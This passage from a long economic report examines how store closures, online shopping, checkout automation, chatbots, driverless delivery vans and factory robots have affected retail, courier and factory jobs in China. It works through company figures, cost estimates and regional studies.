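| Stores at end of year | 505 | 505 | 502 |
| Employees at end of year | 86,226 | 83,957 | 78,391 |
| Employees per store | 171 | 166 | 156 |
| Revenue, billion yuan | 72.6 | 71.6 | 63.4 |
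| Employees per million yuan of revenue | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Employee costs, billion yuan | 9.6 | 8.3 | 7.5 |

The workforce shrank by 7,835 people, or 9%, in two years. A simple calculation divides this into the effect of having fewer stores and the effect of having fewer staff in each:

change in staff = change in stores × old staff per store + new number of stores × change in staff per store

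= (−3 × 170.7) + (502 × −14.587) = −512 − 7,323 = −7,835

About 93% of the fall therefore came from lower staffing per store. This figure slightly overstates the cuts, because Sun Art closed some hypermarkets and opened small supermarkets, which need fewer people. Floor space gives a better comparison for the second year, when it shrank by 0.8% while staff fell 6.6%. The loss of space therefore explains only about 660 of the 5,566 positions lost that year. The headcount also includes head office, where the company cut staff costs too.

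In the second year, Sun Art's sales fell faster than its headcount, so it had more employees per yuan of revenue. Displacement alone would have lowered that ratio. The number of orders stayed about the same while sales at existing stores fell 11%, as customers spent less each time. Sun Art therefore had about 7% fewer employees per order. Orders are probably the better measure of checkout work, and sales the better measure of restocking work.

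Sun Art Retail attributes its lower store staff costs to a reorganised workforce and more part-time employees. In its small supermarkets, "flexible staffing" accounts for nearly 40% of the workforce. Replacing a full-timer with a part-timer can reduce hours without changing the headcount, so total paid hours may have fallen by more than 9%. Excluding a one-off accounting gain, employee costs fell by about 20% over the two years, but lower pay or smaller severance payments could explain part of that fall. The company also credits digital tools with making store labour more efficient in 2024/25, but does not say how many hours they saved.

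### Yonghui: hundreds of closures

Yonghui Superstores had about 1,000 stores at the end of 2023. It opened 7 and closed 232 in 2024, according to the papers for its annual shareholders' meeting. The 2025 figures come from its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores opened | – | 7 | 9 |
| Stores closed | – | 232 | 381 |
| Stores at end of year | 1,000 | 775 | 403 |
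| Revenue, billion yuan | 78.6 | 67.6 | 53.5 |

Yonghui had 49,427 employees at the end of 2025, of whom 47,458 worked in sales, or about 118 per remaining store. The closed stores were among its weakest and probably had fewer staff. If they averaged half as many, the 381 closures of 2025 affected about 22,000 positions.

Yonghui lists severance pay among the costs of closing stores, so some of those workers lost their jobs, though others may have moved to its other stores. The company also sold its subsidiaries in Heilongjiang and Jilin, two northeastern provinces. Any employees who stayed with those subsidiaries no longer counted as Yonghui staff but did not necessarily become unemployed.

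Company headcounts exclude outsourced workers, who make up a smaller share of the workforce in retail than at the parcel companies. Yonghui bought 5.76 million hours of outsourced labour in 2025 for 334 million yuan, or about 58 yuan an hour. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is roughly 2,900 full-time workers, equivalent to about 6% of its own staff.

Automation is an unlikely cause of the closures. Yonghui, which lost 2.6 billion yuan in 2025, attributes them to strong competition and a change of strategy. It has remodelled 315 of its remaining stores on the example of Pangdonglai, a supermarket chain known for its service. The remodelled stores have wider aisles, fewer but better products and more services for customers. Yonghui warns investors that remodelling raises labour costs at first. The company also certified 4,637 employees as skilled workers in 2025, under a programme that pays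 them a skills allowance. Meanwhile, its research and development spending fell by three quarters, to 45 million yuan, because it had largely finished its main information systems.

### How much of the lost business went online

Online shopping took business from large stores over the past decade, but it does not fully explain their recent losses. According to official figures in Sun Art's report, online sales of physical goods rose 5.2% in 2025, to 13.1 trillion yuan, while sales of all goods rose 3.8%, to 44.3 trillion. This implies that offline sales of goods grew by about 3.2%, even as sales at Sun Art's existing stores fell 11%.

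(The published online share of retail sales fell from 26.8% in 2024 to 26.1% in 2025. That must reflect a revision of the statistics, because online sales grew faster than the total.)

Some of the lost customers went to other kinds of shop. In 2025, Sun Art's chairman named discount snack stores as competitors, along with "instant retail", in which a rider delivers goods from a nearby shop or small warehouse. The number of convenience stores kept growing that year, especially in smaller cities and counties, according to KPMG's *2026年中国便利店发展报告* (2026). Xinhua's *China's chain supermarkets, convenience stores report steady gains in 2025* (2026) reports that half of the companies in an industry survey increased their total sales in 2025, up from 38% in 2024. Some hypermarket jobs may therefore have moved to businesses such as snack shops, perhaps with different pay and hours, which would not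 appear in the hypermarket chains' accounts.

To estimate how many shop jobs e-commerce eliminated, researchers would need to compare regions, for instance cities that a delivery network happened to reach early and similar cities that it reached later. Even that comparison would miss new packing jobs in other provinces. Self-employment also complicates the estimate, because a shopkeeper who starts selling online from the back room remains self-employed in retail even if the shop has no customers left.

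### Online groceries need pickers and riders

Supermarket customers do much of the work themselves by walking the aisles, taking goods off the shelves and carrying them home. When they order online, employees do this for them. Monash University's *Workers in Transition* (2025), an Australian study of automation in retail, describes how online shopping shifts the task of collecting goods from shoppers to pickers in the store, while assisted checkouts shift scanning and bagging from staff to shoppers.

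Yonghui sold 10.1 billion yuan of goods online in 2025, equal to about 19% of its revenue. It handled around 301,000 online orders a day, worth an average of 92 yuan each. If each order took 10 minutes to pick and pack, the work would take about 50,000 hours a day, or about 6,300 eight-hour shifts.

The same figures help estimate how jobs change when sales move online. Suppose customers move 100 million yuan of yearly grocery spending from hypermarkets to an app. At Sun Art's current ratio of employees to revenue, hypermarkets would need about 124 employees for those sales. At 92 yuan per order, the same spending equals roughly 3,000 online orders a day. The table is based on 10 minutes to pick an order and either 30 deliveries a day per rider or 250 parcels a day per courier.

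| Work for 3,000 orders a day | Full shifts per day |
|---|---|
| Picking and packing | 62 |
| Delivery by rider, within the hour | 100 |
| Delivery by parcel courier | 12 |

Picking and rider delivery together need 162 shifts a day, not counting staff who receive stock, so instant delivery could need more labour than the store did. Parcel delivery needs far fewer people on the last mile, although sorters and truck drivers also handle each parcel. The picking time and delivery rates are assumptions, and the 124 employees do not all work every day. But the difference between 100 riders and 12 couriers is so large that the effect of e-commerce on jobs must depend heavily on what people buy and how fast they want it.

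Delivery riding is unlikely to suit a 50-year-old cashier who wants regular hours near home. Picking online orders in the store is a closer match, but retailers may move that work elsewhere. Sun Art wants 40% to 50% of its sales to come from online orders, and is opening small warehouses of about 500 square metres to fill those orders. It had nine in March 2026, seven of them less than a year old. The company expects delivery from these warehouses to cost less than delivery from distant hypermarkets, so online growth may create less work in its large stores than it would if they filled all the orders.

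### What happens when a machine takes the payment

In some supermarkets in China, Japan and Singapore, cashiers still scan and pack the goods, but customers pay at a machine. Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, tested how this "scan-only" arrangement affects cashiers' speed. Their experiment took place in Singapore, so it is indirect evidence for China.

The supermarket group had 44 stores, and four of them temporarily had both kinds of checkout. Over 38 days in December 2017 and May 2018, managers moved cashiers between counters daily, so the researchers could compare each cashier with herself. The data cover 38 cashiers and more than 152,000 transactions. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

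ln(items scanned per minute) = a + b × scan-only + differences between cashiers, times and purchases

"Scan-only" equals 1 when a machine takes the payment and 0 otherwise, so b gives the approximate percentage change in scanning speed. The preferred estimate of b was 0.109, which means cashiers scanned about 10.9% faster when a machine took the payment.

Gong and Png argue that collecting money makes scanning harder because both tasks use the same limited attention. At conventional counters, cashiers who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment. Cashiers who were slow at conventional counters also gained the most. Pay is an unlikely explanation, since cashiers received a monthly wage and a bonus that depended on the whole group's profit.

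The result depends on statistical adjustments. The plain average was slightly lower at scan-only counters, at 14.0 items a minute compared with 14.7, because a few extreme values distorted it. The estimated gain was 6% and not statistically significant without adjusting for the store or the cashier, but at least 10% in every version that adjusted for either. Customers also chose their own counter, so slower shoppers might have preferred a human cashier. The researchers found no significant difference in the size or value of purchases, but they had no data on the customers.

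For staffing, the total time per customer matters more than scanning speed:

| Minutes per customer | Conventional | Scan-only |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and packing | 0.532 | 0.474 |
| Collecting payment | 0.126 | 0 |
| Total | 0.658 | 0.474 |

On these figures, one cashier can serve 39% more customers. The measured gain was smaller, about 21% more customers for each hour a counter was open, presumably because cashiers sometimes have no one to serve. With that gain, a store could serve the same number of customers with about 17% fewer counter hours.

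The experiment did not measure whether the supermarket employed fewer people. When there were few customers, managers closed counters and moved the cashiers to packing bags or stocking shelves. The chain had adopted the system in 2015, partly to attract local workers at a time when the government was restricting foreign labour. In those conditions, a store that needs fewer cashiers may simply have fewer vacancies.

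Automating payment would probably save less time in a Chinese store than in the Singapore stores, where 77% of customers at conventional counters paid in cash and mobile payment had not yet caught on. Most Chinese shoppers pay by phone, so cashiers already have less change to count, which was part of the work that the machines took over in Singapore.

Cashiers at one supermarket chain seem to have liked the switch to scan-only checkouts, which spared them the stress of handling money and the risk of giving the wrong change. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers* studied the chain while it was converting its stores. Cashiers compared descriptions of different jobs, and their choices implied that the new arrangement was worth 1.5% to 7.3% of their wages to them. The new arrangement also lowered their heart rate by 3.5%.

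### Self-checkout

With full self-checkout, customers scan, pack and pay for their goods themselves. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study based on interviews with current and former cashiers, argues that such machines pass the work to unpaid customers rather than automate it. Self-checkout displaces cashiers in either case.

Self-checkout can also save much more labour than automating payment alone. Suppose customers take twice as long as the Singapore cashiers, or 1.32 minutes each, and one attendant watches six machines. The six machines can then serve as many customers as three conventional cashiers, so one attendant would replace three cashiers and cut checkout labour by two thirds. This is close to an upper limit, because machines stand idle between customers, and attendants have to help with faulty scans, check ages and watch for theft.

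If a fifth of Sun Art's 171 employees per store had been conventional cashiers in 2024, a similar calculation suggests that scan-only checkouts would have cut about 6 positions per store and self-checkout up to 23. The actual fall was 15. Self-checkout could therefore have caused a reduction of that size, but Sun Art attributes it to reorganisation and part-time work. Determining the cause would require data on each store's staff hours by task before and after it installed the machines.

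### Unmanned shops

From about 2017, Chinese companies tried to run shops without assistants. The start-up BingoBox put small glass shops in residential areas, and Alibaba and JD.com opened shops without cashiers. A customer typically scanned a code with a phone to open the door, which linked the visit to an account. Some shops identified what the customer was taking by radio tags on each product, which a reader near the exit could detect without anyone scanning a barcode. Others relied more on cameras and sensors. The customer paid by phone, or the system charged the account automatically.

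These shops still needed workers to deliver goods, fill shelves, clean and help customers who could not get in or out. Those that used radio tags also needed someone to attach them, a task that ordinary shops don't have. If a shop sells 500 items a day and each tag takes 10 seconds to attach, tagging takes almost an hour and a half of work a day, and the shop must also pay for the tags.

Many of the early unmanned shops closed within a few years, probably because a small shop has little checkout labour to save. One assistant often serves customers, stocks shelves and heats food during the same shift, so automating payment does not eliminate the job. The owner has to remove the other tasks too, which usually means selling a narrower range of packaged goods. According to KPMG, convenience stores have instead been adding neighbourhood services and ready-to-eat food. Much of that is easier with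 someone behind the counter.

### Chatbots and computer-generated presenters

For online sellers, the equivalents of shop assistants are chat staff, who answer questions about sizes and refunds, and presenters, who demonstrate products in live video broadcasts. Software can now do part of both jobs. Chatbots handle routine questions, as they do at the parcel companies, and computer-generated presenters read sales scripts in synthetic voices and can continue through the night.

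The number of hours a computer-generated presenter broadcasts is a poor measure of lost work. If a seller employs a person for six hours in the evening and adds eight hours of generated video overnight, nobody has lost any hours, and the extra sales may even create work for packers. If the seller then ends the evening shift, the software has displaced the human presenter, and perhaps the camera operator and assistant too. Total broadcast hours and sales could rise in both cases, so the lost work would show up only in the paid hours of the people involved.

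Traditional retailers are also interested in AI for office work. In May 2026 Sun Art's chairman said the company planned to use it to help choose products, manage stock and run marketing. The recent savings at its head office have other causes. Administrative staff costs fell by 345 million yuan in the year to March 2026, but 198 million of that was the one-off accounting gain, and the company credits its other administrative savings to centralising head-office resources.

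## Driverless delivery vans and the future of couriers

Even with sorting machines and dispatch software, people do most of the carrying. Driverless vans have begun to take over part of it, usually the run between a depot and a neighbourhood parcel station. People still load and unload the vans, and a courier or the customer carries the parcel the rest of the way to the door. So far the vans threaten the jobs of short-haul drivers more than those of couriers, who lose one task out of many.

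### A courier's day with a van

Couriers at a YTO Express outlet in Foshan, Guangdong province, used to carry parcels to a neighbourhood station on electric three-wheelers, and needed at least two trips to move 1,000 parcels. Since 2025, a driverless van about the size of a golf cart has made the 3-kilometre trip through ordinary traffic in about 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026). A courier loads the bags, closes the door and taps "depart" on a phone.

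| Task | With the van |
|---|---|
| Sorting parcels by route at the outlet | Left |
| Loading parcels for the station | Left |
| Setting the van off by phone | Added |
| Driving to the station and back | Removed on this route |
| Unloading and scanning at the station | Left |
| Phoning customers and carrying parcels to their doors | Left, with more time for it |
| Collecting parcels from senders | Left, with more time for it |
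| Going out to a van that has stopped | Added |

The article covers loading, driving, collections and deliveries. The other rows are normal work at outlets of this kind. The last row comes from a postal station in Luoyang. Dahe Daily's *交警吐槽“它听不懂人话，根本不听指挥”* (2026) reports that the station's only van froze on the road twice in a year after braking hard, and staff had to go and restart it.

The Foshan outlet estimates that the cost of short transfers fell by about 30% and the time couriers spend shuttling by about 40%. If a courier used to shuttle for two hours of a ten-hour day, a 40% cut would free 48 minutes, leaving 10% more time for other work. The outlet's manager said couriers could use the time to collect and deliver more parcels. One outlet can get more parcels by winning customers from its rivals, but the industry as a whole is limited by total parcel volume. If every courier handled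 10% more parcels while volume grew 4%, roughly the growth rate in 2026, the industry would need about 5.5% fewer couriers.

Some of the couriers' work also moves to other workers. In March 2026, Shenzhen opened its roads to driverless vans at night. Couriers at one JD.com station there used to arrive at 6 a.m. to unload and sort parcels. Now vans bring the parcels overnight, a night shift sorts them, and the couriers start at 6:30 or 7, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *深圳无人夜间物流* (2026). Counting only the couriers' hours would overstate how much labor the station saved.

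The vans save more time where distances are long. 青岛早报's *顺丰单次投放46台无人车* (2025) describes an SF Express outlet in rural Qingdao where a van makes four runs a day to a village 15 kilometres away, saving the courier 15 minutes each time. The hour saved each day matters because the courier covers eight villages and handles about 150 parcels a day.

A few vans replace the courier entirely because customers come out to collect their deliveries themselves. 青岛早报's *无人派件车驶进高校* (2023) describes a van with 36 compartments that stopped outside the dormitories on a Qingdao campus, where students came down, scanned a code and took their parcels. The van delivered about 100 parcels a day, which the local SF manager compared to one courier's work. China Daily's *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (2026) reports that some Qingdao residents now collect groceries from a van in the same way,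 for 9.9 yuan a delivery.

### How many vans there are

The State Post Bureau counted just over 6,000 driverless delivery vehicles in large-scale use at the end of 2024. A transport association put the fleet at 35,000 a year later and about 47,000 at the end of March 2026, according to Yicai's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China's Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers*. Falling prices led to this rapid growth. Lu (2025) reports in *Chinese Couriers Buy More Self-Driving Vans as Product Prices Fall* that delivery companies took about 15,000 vans in the first seven months of 2025, over 60% of them after makers cut prices that spring.

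Two makers supplied nearly 90% of the March 2026 fleet. Zelos, which now includes the vans of Alibaba's logistics arm Cainiao, had 25,000 vans, and Neolix had 17,000. By October, Neolix claimed more than 30,000, though that figure covers over 20 countries and regions, according to *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026).

Figures for the companies that use the vans are less complete. JD Logistics reports "thousands" in regular operation across more than 20 provinces. China Post had 65 in Shenzhen in June 2026, according to Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *首条无人车夜间快递线路开通* (2026). All logistics companies in the city had a total of 837 in July, on 2,890 routes, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026). That is a small number for one of the cities most welcoming to the vans.

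Yicai puts the vans' share of express deliveries at 0.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. At 2025 volumes, 0.7% is about 3.8 million parcels a day, or 81 for each of the 47,000 vans. Yet China Daily reports that more than 20 vans at one Hangzhou station each carry at least 1,500 parcels a day. The Chinese version of Yicai's story calls the 0.7% a "penetration rate", so it may measure the share of suitable vehicles or sites that have switched, not the share of parcels.

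At the Hangzhou rate, about 363,000 vans could carry every parcel in China once. The number needed would be higher, since many routes have few parcels and volume peaks before holidays. But the China Federation of Logistics & Purchasing, an industry body, forecasts sales of 860,000 vans a year by 2030. If sales came anywhere near that, the run from depot to station could be largely automated within a few years.

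Drones still carry a small share of deliveries. Shenzhen's drones made over a million cargo flights a year by the end of 2025, and those at one park deliver more than 300 meals and other orders a day, according to 时代财经's *APEC深圳打工人图鉴* (2026). By comparison, Meituan alone handled about 60 million orders a day in 2023. Drones make more sense in mountainous areas. In June 2026, JD Logistics opened a network in Sichuan that serves 78 villages, some within seven minutes. Xinhua's *AI takes on bigger role in China's express delivery* (2026) describes places where a drone lowers the parcel into a locker and the customer collects it with a code, without a courier on site.

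### What a van saves

JD.com's engineers worked out the case for replacing couriers years ago. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Last-mile Delivery Vehicles in Complex Traffic Environments*, put a courier's salary at almost $20,000 a year and the workload at 110 parcels a day, or nearly $0.50 per parcel. That price only works if the courier never takes a day off:

$20,000 / (110 × 365) = $0.498

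They estimated that a van delivering 60 parcels a day would cut the cost by 22%. They also wrote that automating 5% of all deliveries in the market would save $7.64 billion a year. That can't be right, because even at 2025's much larger volume, delivering 5% of all parcels at $0.50 each would cost only about $5 billion in total.

An update needs several assumptions:

- **Courier.** JD Logistics spent 44.5 billion yuan on operational staff in the first half of 2026, or about 11,700 yuan a month per person. This average includes warehouse workers, riders and social insurance. At 26 ten-hour days a month, it comes to 450 yuan a day or 45 yuan an hour. The courier's own vehicle is left out.
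- **Van.** A common Neolix model sells for 125,000 yuan, or 2,600 a month over four years without interest, including repairs and insurance. Electricity costs up to 20 yuan a day. Both figures come from a county in Shandong, in Qilu Evening News' *不光能送快递，县乡干洗店、回收站都用上了无人配送车* (2026). The van works every day, and there is no separate software fee.
- **Supervision.** One person, paid like the courier, watches 20 vans from a control room for ten hours a day. This ratio is a guess.
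- **Loading.** Putting 100 parcels into separate compartments takes an hour.

The van then costs about 129 yuan a day before loading.

| | Parcels a day | Yuan per parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Courier, to the door | 110 | 4.09 |
| Courier, to the door | 250 | 1.80 |
| Van, customer comes to the kerb | 60 | 2.60 |
| Van, customer comes to the kerb | 100 | 1.74 |

At the earlier paper's workloads of 60 and 110 parcels, the van is now 36% cheaper than the courier, up from 22%. Most of that increase comes from assuming that the courier takes days off. If the courier worked all 365 days, the saving would be 26%, so the economics have changed less than the falling price of vans suggests. A van that hands over 100 parcels a day at the kerb barely breaks even against a courier who delivers 250, and the customer gets a worse service.

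The result also depends on the guess about how many vans one person can supervise. If one person could watch only five, the van's cost at 100 parcels a day would rise from 1.74 to 2.42 yuan per parcel. When a van has a problem at night, Shenzhen requires operators to respond online within 5 minutes and reach the van within 15, which limits how many vans each employee can cover.

The van has a much clearer advantage on the run between depot and station. Loading costs can be left out because someone has to load a three-wheeler too. At 1,500 parcels a day, the van costs about 0.09 yuan per parcel. A Neolix dealer in Shandong quoted 0.08 yuan for a fully loaded van, compared with 0.24 yuan by hand. The dealer has an interest in selling vans, but the 0.09 yuan estimate supports the quoted van cost for a busy route.

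The van needs to carry about 540 parcels a day to bring its cost below 0.24 yuan per parcel. In Shenzhen's Pingshan district, five postal vans carried about 1,300 items during the day, or 260 each, which works out to 0.50 yuan per item. The post office still reported a 10% saving, so its old transfers must have cost more than the dealer's figure, since routes with few parcels are expensive for human drivers too.

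Today's rents may also be too low to last. An executive at SAIC Maxus, which makes vans, estimated that running one costs 2,000 to 2,500 yuan a month, and Yicai found that customers' tenders were already below 2,000. If rents rose to 4,000 yuan a month, a busy transfer route would still cost only 0.12 yuan per parcel, but the van at the kerb would become clearly more expensive than the faster courier.

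Driverless vans make transfers cheap but lower the cost of delivery only slightly, because the expensive part of the last mile is the walk to the door, which they have hardly reduced. Even on the busiest routes, a van saves about 0.15 yuan per parcel, less than a tenth of what the faster courier costs.

### Effects on drivers and couriers

Nobody seems to have measured the vans' effect on jobs with a comparison group. The available figures come from outlet managers, who compare their own sites before and after buying the vans and usually have a reason to view the purchase favorably.

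There are some fairly direct accounts of drivers being displaced. A J&T outlet in a Shandong county put five vans on its rural routes in 2026, and they now carry almost half the parcels for the county's village stations. The manager told Qilu Evening News that work on that scale used to need full-time drivers in shifts and now needs two sorters to load the vans. A local dry cleaner no longer needs someone to carry clothes between its branches. Neither business said what happened to the drivers.

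In Nantong, a textile centre near Shanghai, three-wheeler drivers cost small workshops at least 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. The SAIC Maxus executive said in 第一财经's *比司机便宜一半，无人物流车还是不赚钱* (2026) that a van rents for 2,500 yuan and that vans spread quickly there. A manager at Hangzhou's postal company told the reporter 寿 that the vans would free drivers for other jobs, such as collecting parcels from homes. This was a plan, and it does not show how many drivers moved to those jobs.

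The SF manager in rural Qingdao said that one van does the work of a young man. If each of the 47,000 vans had displaced one worker, the jobs lost would still be few compared with the roughly 500,000 people in ZTO's network alone. A van that runs around the clock could displace more than one driver, but many others save couriers only part of a day. With one supervisor for every 20 vans, the fleet would need about 2,350 people in control rooms on each shift, plus technicians to survey routes and rescue stranded vans. Some of this work goes to people who already have jobs, such as the safety staff at Shenzhen bus depots who now charge and park the vans as part of their normal rounds.

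The largest reported change for couriers was at a China Post branch in Pingshan. A courier there used to deliver 400 to 500 items a day and now delivers 700 to 800, with vans bringing the parcels, according to CCTV Finance's *“网约无人车”，来了* (2026). The manager didn't give working hours, so some of the gain may come from longer days or from leaving more parcels at collection points. If the figures are right and volume stayed the same, the branch would need about 40% fewer couriers.

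The vans' effect on pay is even less clear. The manager of the JD.com station in Shenzhen said they save each courier several hours a day and that incomes have risen, but gave no amounts. None of these accounts gives piece rates from before and after the vans were introduced. If the rate stays the same, a courier who goes from 450 parcels to 750 earns two thirds more. But an outlet could cut the rate by a third on the grounds that the job has become easier, and the courier would then deliver 300 more parcels for 11% more pay.

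Some of the labour that driverless vans save may have been unpaid. *Buy with 1-Click* (2023), based on participant observation at a Beijing parcel station, describes how the work draws in couriers' families. If a courier's wife used to help with the morning sorting without pay, a van that makes her help unnecessary improves the family's life without changing employment figures.

Public anxiety goes well beyond what this evidence supports. Radio Free Asia's *连快递员都不安全了？* (2026) notes that courier and rider jobs kept many people in work when property and internet companies slowed down, and raises the question of what happens if those jobs disappear too. The fear is reasonable, but the article has no data on jobs already lost.

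### Liu Qiangdong's forecast

That article responded to JD.com's founder, Liu Qiangdong, who told a business forum in June 2026 that robots would eventually make all deliveries. "There will be no need for delivery workers," he said, adding that he did not want the company's 700,000 employees, who include other frontline staff as well as couriers, to end up without jobs or income. TechNode's *JD.com founder says delivery workers will no longer be needed in future* (2026) reports that JD.com has a retraining programme for them.

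Liu gave no date, so the forecast can't fail. It is more useful to ask what would have to change first.

The hardest part is the handover at the door. A robot would have to leave the van, get through the gate, use the lift or climb the stairs, and find someone to take the parcel. A courier who delivers 250 parcels in ten hours spends an average of 2.4 minutes on each. A robot that took six minutes per parcel and worked 15 hours a day, which covers most of the time people are awake, would deliver 150. To match the courier's 1.80 yuan per parcel, the robot, its share of a van and its supervision could together cost up to 8,100 yuan a month. That budget is plausible, since it is over three times the van's rent, but it is unclear whether any robot can do the job reliably at that speed.

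Couriers could also lose much of their work without stair-climbing robots if companies persuade customers to collect everything from lockers, stations or vans. This seems more likely for cheap parcels than for refrigerators or hot meals. Meituan's early vans could not handle the unpredictable routes and tight timing of food delivery, according to The Wire China, so JD.com's riders may be harder to replace than its couriers.

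Regulation is unsettled as well. Dahe Daily found that cities disagree on whether the vans belong in the cycle lane or the road, and speed limits range from 15 to 45 kilometres an hour. A traffic police officer in Henan described a van that kept pushing forward on a green light while he was holding back traffic for schoolchildren. He finally had to clear the people and let the van through. An August 2026 draft revision of the traffic law would make companies liable for violations by self-driving vehicles, according to Huxiu's *一台没有方向盘的车，撞上了一群靠方向盘吃饭的人* (2026), which is mainly about taxis. Officials may also slow the vans to protect jobs. In a draft, the cyber-security regulator tells developers not to apply AI "with the goal of replacing human employment", according to *(Robots) serve the people*.

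Liu's forecasting record gives some reason for doubt. In 2018 he hoped for full automation, but JD Logistics' workforce has since doubled, partly because of acquisitions and food delivery. The Wire China reports that JD.com was testing over 300 vans by 2020, but that the programme lost momentum and its operations team turned to outside suppliers.

Alibaba was also too optimistic. According to *Alibaba's Driverless Robots Just Made Their One Millionth E-commerce Delivery* (Chou, 2021), the company had about 200 delivery robots in 2021 and planned to have 10,000 within three years. Three years later, the State Post Bureau counted only a little over 6,000 nationwide.

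In 2025 the national fleet grew almost sixfold, so a forecast made at the end of 2024 from the technology's missed targets would have been badly wrong. Those misses are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but they are much weaker evidence that couriers' jobs are safe. The growth also came from fixed routes that vans already handled well, so it is little help in predicting when machines will be able to carry parcels upstairs.

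## Regional studies of robots, smart logistics and local jobs

The strongest estimates of how automation affected Chinese workers concern factory robots, not warehouse robots or driverless delivery vans. There seems to be no regional comparison of similar quality for sorting machines or dispatch software, so the factory studies are only indirect evidence about shops and delivery. They are still relevant because people who lose factory jobs, or never get them, may become delivery riders.

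### Measuring a city's exposure to robots

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts the robots in each country by industry but not by city. Economists therefore estimate each city's robot exposure from the industries it used to have. In Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, the formula for city c in year t is:

exposure(c,t) = Σ share(c,s) × robots(s,t) / workers(s)

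Here share(c,s) is the share of the city's jobs that were in industry s in 2000, robots(s,t) is the number of robots in that industry nationwide in year t, and workers(s) is the industry's national workforce in 2000, in thousands. China had hardly any robots in 2000, so differences in exposure come almost entirely from later growth. Using job shares from 2000 matters because robots may have changed the current shares.

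The table works through two invented cities. Everyone not listed works in an industry without robots.

| | Rise in robots per 1,000 workers nationwide | Share of jobs, city A | Share of jobs, city B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20 | 10% | 1% |
| Electronics | 5 | 20% | 4% |
| Furniture | 0.2 | 5% | 30% |
| **Rise in exposure** | | **3.01** | **0.46** |

City A's figure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 3.01 robots per thousand workers. If employment then falls 3% in city A and 1% in city B, the method attributes the two-point gap to the difference in exposure, or about 0.8 points for each extra robot per thousand workers.

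Comparing robot use with local jobs could get cause and effect backwards, because electronics factories, for example, might buy robots when they can't find enough workers. To avoid this, Giuntella and colleagues use an instrument, a second variable that predicts robot use but should have no other link to Chinese jobs. They build it by replacing China's robots per worker in each industry with the average for nine European countries. A labour shortage in Guangdong should not affect how many robots a German factory buys, while better and cheaper robots lead factories in both countries to buy more. The estimate uses only the part of Chinese robot exposure that European robot use predicts.

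The instrument fails if something else affected the same industries at the same time, such as a worldwide slump in electronics. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without electronics, without vehicles, with job shares from 1982, and with controls for trade and foreign investment, and the results were similar.

Even if the instrument works perfectly, the method measures only differences between cities, so it misses any effect robots had on all of them equally. If robots made cars cheaper and this raised employment by 1% everywhere, the percentage gap in employment between cities A and B would not change.

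### Fewer jobs and longer hours

Giuntella and colleagues used the China Family Panel Studies, a survey Peking University runs every two years, to follow 7,098 people who were aged 16 to 59 and had non-farm wage jobs in 2010. The survey returns to the same people, so the researchers could track how each person's situation changed as robots arrived. The table shows the effect of a rise in exposure to robots of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely exposure varied across cities and years.

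| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | −5.4 percentage points, or about 7% |
| Chance of being unemployed | +4.3 points |
| Chance of having left the labour force | +1.2 points (not significant) |
| Hourly earnings | −7.8% |
| Hours worked per month | +8.0% |
| Annual earnings | no significant change |

The last three rows cover people who still had jobs. They worked about 220 hours a month on average, so an 8% increase is nearly 18 extra hours a month. The longer hours cancelled out the lower hourly pay, so an annual wage figure would not have shown the loss.

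The article's abstract gives the fall in labour force participation as 1%, but that estimate is imprecise. An earlier working paper, *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), put the rise in hours at 14%, compared with 8% in the published article. The published figure comes from a smaller sample of people with complete data on both pay and hours, which may explain part of the difference.

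The results for pay and hours are less secure than those for employment. They stop in 2014 because a technical problem left many people's earnings out of the 2016 survey. The instrument is also much weaker in this smaller sample. A standard test of how well European robots predict Chinese exposure gives 12, barely above the usual minimum of 10, compared with 269 for employment. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *工业机器人的应用如何影响劳动时长？*, also found that robots made overtime more likely, especially for low earners, but they used the same survey up to 2018, so their result is not fully independent confirmation.

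Employment fell most among people who had not gone beyond middle school, by 7.2 points, while people with at least three years of college saw no significant change. Workers aged 45 to 59 lost more jobs than younger ones, and men lost more than women. Among people who kept working, women increased their hours more than men did.

Younger people responded by training. The share of those aged 16 to 24 who took technical or work-related courses rose by 4.2 percentage points. It did not rise among those over 45, some of whom retired early instead, though early retirement rose only from 0.4% to 0.6% of the sample.

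The 2022 working paper also covered families, a subject the published article dropped. Households did not detectably cut their spending or savings, but they borrowed more. The share with debts other than a mortgage rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of about 20%. Workers had slightly fewer children but put more effort into raising them. Enrolment in after-school classes rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a quarter, and children saw their parents more often, probably because parents took over care from grandparents. The extra time together may be good for the children, but parents who are home because a factory stopped hiring may not see it as a benefit.

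### Why companies with robots can grow while cities lose jobs

Studies of individual companies often find the opposite. Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, used records of companies' robot imports between 2001 and 2012, when imports supplied over 80% of China's robots. Companies that adopted robots became more productive, employed more people, paid higher average wages and gained market share.

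This is consistent with the job losses in exposed cities because companies with robots take market share from those without. Suppose a city has two factories, each with 1,000 workers and 100,000 orders a year. The first buys robots, which cut its labour per order by 30%. It lowers its prices, and its orders rise to 160,000. Of the 60,000 extra orders, 50,000 come from the second factory and 10,000 are new. The first factory now needs 1,000 × 1.6 × 0.7 = 1,120 workers, and the second needs 500. Employment rises by 12% at the first factory but falls by 19% across the two, from 2,000 to 1,620.

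Evidence from elsewhere supports this explanation. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu, Ozgen and colleagues (2025) found that when a company adopts robots, employment falls at its competitors. In China, Song and Zuo (2022), in *工业机器人如何影响中国劳动力市场？*, measured robot use by industry, not by company. They found that listed manufacturers in industries with more robots created fewer jobs and cut more. This result is an average across companies, including those that lost orders to competitors with robots.

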